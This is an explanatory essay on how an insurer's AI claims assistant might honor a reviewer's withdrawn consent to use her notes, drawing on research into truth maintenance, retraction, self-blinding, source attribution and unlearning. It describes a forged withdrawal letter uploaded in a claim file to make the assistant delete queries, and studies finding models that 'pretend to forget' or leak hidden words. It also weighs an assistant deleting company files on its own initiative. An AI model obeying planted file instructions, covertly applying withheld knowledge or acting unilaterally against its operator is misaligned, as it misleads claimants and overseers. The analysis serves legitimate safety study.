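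Suppose a homeowner reported a burst pipe nine weeks late and also claimed for ruined furniture. The assistant has read a note in which Mara advises accepting a late report if the story stays the same under dull questions, and querying paperwork that is a little too complete. It has also read a company policy that lawyers wrote before Mara was hired, under which late notice doesn't matter if the company can still establish what happened. The homeowner gave matching answers in two calls, a plumber took dated photographs of the leak, and the furniture receipts are oddly complete.

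| Conclusion | Sets of premises that are enough | After Mara withdraws her note |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the late report | {note, matching answers} or {policy, dated photographs} | Stands |
| Query the furniture | {note, perfect receipts} | Falls |
| Send a letter that does both | {note, matching answers, perfect receipts} or {note, policy, dated photographs, perfect receipts} | Falls |

The assistant should keep the paragraph accepting the late report, base it on the policy, and remove the paragraph about the furniture. Removing it only reopens the question of whether the furniture claim is genuine, so the assistant has to assess the receipts again without the note or pass them to a person.

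People usually retract a premise because they doubt it, but Mara's note may be as accurate as ever. The assistant drops the query because it no longer has permission to rely on the note, and truth maintenance is only a way to track which conclusions depend on it. If Mara had agreed that the company could finish open cases on the old terms, the letter could go out unchanged.

The assistant might also search the fraud manual for another reason to query the furniture. American courts face a similar problem when police enter a building unlawfully and then get a warrant to search it. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the evidence if the warrant had an independent source, but not if what the officers saw during the unlawful entry had prompted them to seek it. The insurer could apply the same test by giving the claim to a fresh copy of the assistant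 that has never read Mara's note.

### Who keeps the record of reasons?

Several recent systems adapt truth maintenance to language models, including *PACMI* (2026), which applies it to an AI agent's written memories. Retraction is easy once a system has recorded what depends on what. In *Grounded Continuation* (2026), it takes time proportional to the size of the record and requires no model calls. Making the record is hard because a model has to judge what each of its own conclusions depends on.

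In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had Claude Sonnet build a *knowledge graph*, a linked collection of facts and summaries, from 300 abstracts on cancer research, 61 of them from papers that had since been retracted. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers, as existing systems do, reduced the share of searches that returned contaminated material only from 32.2 to 28.0 percent.

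Choudhary therefore had the model record, as it created each item, which sets of evidence would be enough to support it. To check a record, Choudhary removed some of the evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Records for narrow claims, such as that two names refer to the same thing, were right 68 percent of the time in one test and 85 percent in another. Records for whole summaries were right only about a third of the time, and the errors nearly always meant keeping a summary that had lost its support. When the model recorded its evidence sentence by sentence, accuracy rose to 100 and 88 percent. The insurer's assistant should likewise record its reasons for each sentence of a letter as it writes.

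Those reasons would be hard to reconstruct later by rerunning the task. Two graphs the model built from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, whereas removing the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

Without a record, the assistant has to work out which conclusions still hold, and models tend to discard too much. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten models to choose among three candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. Every model correctly chose the candidate with priority. The researchers then withdrew the statement giving that candidate priority and asked again. The models were right 93.1 percent of the time when someone else had the highest score, but only 46.7 percent of the time when the original candidate had it and should still have won.

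Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the lower figure to 74.5 percent. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of about three percentage points across four kinds of task. Training on similar problems added 31 to 53 points, depending on the task, but little of that gain carried over to other tasks. These were fairly small models, and the leading assistants may do better. In the burst-pipe case, the typical mistake would be to reject the late report along with the furniture query, even though the policy still supports accepting the report.

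A shared topic isn't enough to show dependence. *TRACE* (2026) applies an explicit revocation directly but checks any implied dependency against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel recommendation, but a later chat about trains doesn't.

### Can a model disregard what it has read?

A record of reasons doesn't stop the note from influencing the assistant while the text remains in view. Judges and jurors often fail to ignore what they have heard, and telling a language model to ignore something can make matters worse.

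Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the answers with and without the person's race and gender. In the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, adding these details typically raised or lowered the odds of a yes by a factor of about 4. The factor rose to about 12 when they told the model to ignore the details, and to about 235 when they asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known them. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. The instructions partly reduced the average favoritism toward some groups, but they moved individual decisions further from the ones the models made without the details.

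It worked much better to send the question, with the details removed, to a fresh copy of the same model and show the first copy the answer. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and someone else, the two models accepted the fresh copy's verdict 85 and 79 percent of the time, and more readily when it favored the user. An insurer that uses this method should therefore let the fresh copy decide, so that the copy that has read Mara's note can't overrule it.

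If the company can remove the note, it shouldn't rely on an instruction to ignore it. Such instructions sometimes work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models changed their scores after seeing scores supposedly from earlier evaluations. In one test, a warning reduced the average effect on GPT-4.1's accuracy to zero, give or take five percentage points. But in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), an instruction to disregard the wording of a tool's description failed with two of the four models. Better memory doesn't seem to help, according to *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, which tested models on 2,000 dialogues containing information they were supposed to set aside.

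### Can a model tell where its knowledge came from?

If the assistant trained on Mara's work, it may still question the perfect receipts without her note. Choudhary warns that a model can supply missing evidence from its weights and reach a conclusion that none of the remaining sources supports. It would help if the assistant could tell which of its ideas came from documents and which from training.

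Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four models simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, after showing them a one-sentence document. They then asked whether each answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. The models usually credited the document if it contained the answer and their own knowledge if it didn't.

To find out how the models did this, the researchers edited the stored results of a model's earlier processing, which it uses when it continues a conversation. Once the model had answered, removing or replacing the stored results for the document never changed its report. But when the researchers replaced the results for the question and answer with those from a run that used a different kind of document, the report always changed to match that run. The models therefore rely on a trace left by answering the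 question and don't reread the document. This also suggests that if Mara's note is cut out of a conversation, traces of it remain in everything the assistant processed afterward. The company should restart the task from before the assistant read the note.

These tests used only runs where the model's first report was as expected, so they don't show how accurate such reports usually are. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models were nearly always right about sources in single trials, but the pattern changed after a delay, and after corrections their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. A reader also can't check the report from the answer alone, because when a document and the model's memory agree, the text looks the same whichever one the model used (*The Attribution Blind Spot*, 2026).

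If someone asks the assistant whether it learned to distrust tidy paperwork from Mara, its answer is a guess. Even a perfectly accurate report from the assistant could show only that the idea came from training, not whether it came from Mara, a colleague or an old textbook. The company should look at its training records instead.

### Rules for the assistant

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines for model behavior contain no specific rule about revoked consent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the product developer's instructions, then the user's. Under the spec, models should also protect private information and avoid misleading people, including by leaving out something that would change their understanding. OpenAI acknowledges in the spec that its models don't yet fully reflect it.

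Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly places more trust in *operators*, the businesses that deploy Claude, than in users. It sets a very high standard of honesty and advises Claude on balancing honesty with compassion and the protection of sensitive information. Operators can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why.

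Under either document, an assistant could stop using Mara's notes because the insurer told it to. The documents give less guidance if Mara withdraws her consent and the insurer tells the assistant to carry on. The insurer is the operator, and it may have a legitimate reason, such as an agreement to finish open cases. The assistant could ask about the reason, object, or decline part of the work. Deleting the company's files on its own initiative would be hard to reconcile with either document.

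The strongest case is for having the assistant stop both retrieving and citing a revoked source. If it stopped citing Mara's notes but kept retrieving them, it would still be using them, and that use would be harder to detect.

The assistant should also refuse to rebuild Mara's judgment on request. A reviewer who misses her advice might ask it to answer as she would, or to write a new skill file about her from colleagues' recollections. This is feasible because *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* accepts a user's short description of a person as source material. Mara doesn't own her way of judging, so the rule can't cover everything that resembles it. The assistant may still help a colleague write down his own methods, including those he learned from her, and may follow ordinary instructions such as being wary of perfect receipts. But a file that gives answers in Mara's name presents her as still advising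 the company, and the insurer accepted her work on terms that let her end that role.

The assistant should never claim to have forgotten something unless someone can show that it is gone. If Mara asks, it can tell her that it no longer has access to her notes, that the company trained it on her work, and that it can't tell what effect the training still has. It should say this only if the company has given it those facts, because a model can also falsely claim to remember being trained on someone's work.

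Users need to know what the withdrawal changed. In the burst-pipe case, the assistant should tell the reviewer that it has removed the furniture query and that someone needs to assess the receipts again. Users would soon stop reading a notice that appeared on every letter, so the assistant should mention only changes that affect a decision or make it less reliable. The homeowner needs to know the new decision but not about Mara.

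Finally, Mara may tell the assistant itself that she is withdrawing her consent, in the middle of a chat about something else. It can't delete her notes from the company's servers, and a sympathetic reply would leave her thinking that it had. It should send her request to whoever can act on it, then tell her that it has done so and what hasn't happened yet. The company has to give it a way to send such requests.

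### Hard cases

A request to withdraw may be forged. Suppose the homeowner with the perfect receipts uploads a letter, supposedly from Mara, withdrawing her notes and demanding that the company delete every query based on them. The 2024 version of OpenAI's spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, requires a model to treat instructions inside a file as information, not as orders. The assistant should therefore report the letter to a person and delete nothing. It could stop using her notes while someone checks, because a pause is easy to reverse. But the forger may only need a pause long enough for the claim to be paid, so the assistant should also hold the furniture payment until a person has decided.

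When the law requires the company to preserve claim files, the company keeps Mara's original note in the file but excludes it from the assistant's searches, and the assistant must not tell her that the note has been deleted. The company also needs a short record that Mara withdrew consent, because without it, restoring a backup could put her notes back into use.

A safety warning may depend on a revoked source. Suppose Mara's note is the only place where anyone connected three claims involving carbon monoxide leaks from the same model of water heater. A family with that heater now files a claim about a damp wall. Truth maintenance would drop the warning if applied mechanically. But Mara has withdrawn her permission without questioning the danger, and the family's safety clearly outweighs her objection. The assistant should tell them to stop using the heater and have it inspected, and should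 alert a person at the company, who can check the three claim files. Those files support the warning without Mara's note. If she had withdrawn the note because she had confused two models of heater, the assistant would need to check the facts before repeating the warning as true.

Explaining why the assistant can't give certain advice can expose the person who withdrew consent. If Mara was the only reviewer who handled flooded basements, and the assistant says that a contributor on flooded basements has withdrawn, the whole office will know who it was. The assistant should instead say that it can't currently give reliable advice on such claims and that a senior reviewer should look at them. The company could use the same wording for every gap, whether the cause is a withdrawal, an expired license or a technical fault.

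Ordinary software should supply that sentence, and the assistant shouldn't see the reason for it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked them to write a story. The word never appeared, but a second model shown two stories could identify which one went with the word up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most models steered conspicuously away from it. One model hiding the word "patience" wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall and speeds off in his car. Short jokes leaked nothing, largely because the models kept telling the same few jokes, and a fixed notice is safe for the same reason.

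### Does withholding an answer honor the withdrawal?

The company can't retrain the assistant by Tuesday afternoon, but it can block some of the assistant's answers immediately. Doing so arguably honors Mara's withdrawal. A doctor keeps a patient's secret by not repeating it, and nobody asks the doctor to forget it. Mara gave permission for her judgment to be used, so if it no longer affects any claimant, it may not matter that some trace of it remains in the weights. Blocking also protects her during the months it takes the company to prepare a new model.

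The objection is that a model can withhold an answer it has already worked out. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) describes models trained to "forget" certain facts on request, with up to 95 percent accuracy. The paper concludes that the models "pretend to forget," because the correct answer appeared in their middle layers and persisted until the last layer, where they switched to forgetting.

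Pretending not to know a fact may be enough. If the assistant knows Mara's home address but never reveals or acts on it, she has most of what she wants. Judgment is different because the assistant uses it in making decisions, even if it never mentions it. If the assistant queries the homeowner's perfect receipts for Mara's reason but doesn't state that reason, it has applied her judgment and hidden this from both her and the homeowner. That is worse than using her judgment openly, because neither of them can object to something they can't see.

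If the company blocked the decision itself, so that the assistant never queried perfect receipts, it might discard other reviewers' judgment along with hers, since they may have queried some of those receipts too. Some unlearning methods also remove too much. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that models that had unlearned a fact also got worse at using it when it was supplied again in the prompt. If a colleague then explained his own suspicion of the receipts to the assistant, it might not be able to use his explanation.

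A more precise filter would block only the decisions that the assistant learned to make from Mara. To recognize them, the filter would need a working model of how she judges claims, so the company would have to keep that model in order to stop using her judgment. Whoever controls the filter could also switch it off.

Blocking is therefore a reasonable way to protect a secret, and a reasonable temporary measure for judgment if the blocked claims go to a person. The company could treat it as permanent only if the assistant's decisions matched those of a model that never learned from Mara, and checking this would require training such a model. Until then, the company should tell Mara that it has blocked certain uses of her work, not that it has removed her work from the assistant.
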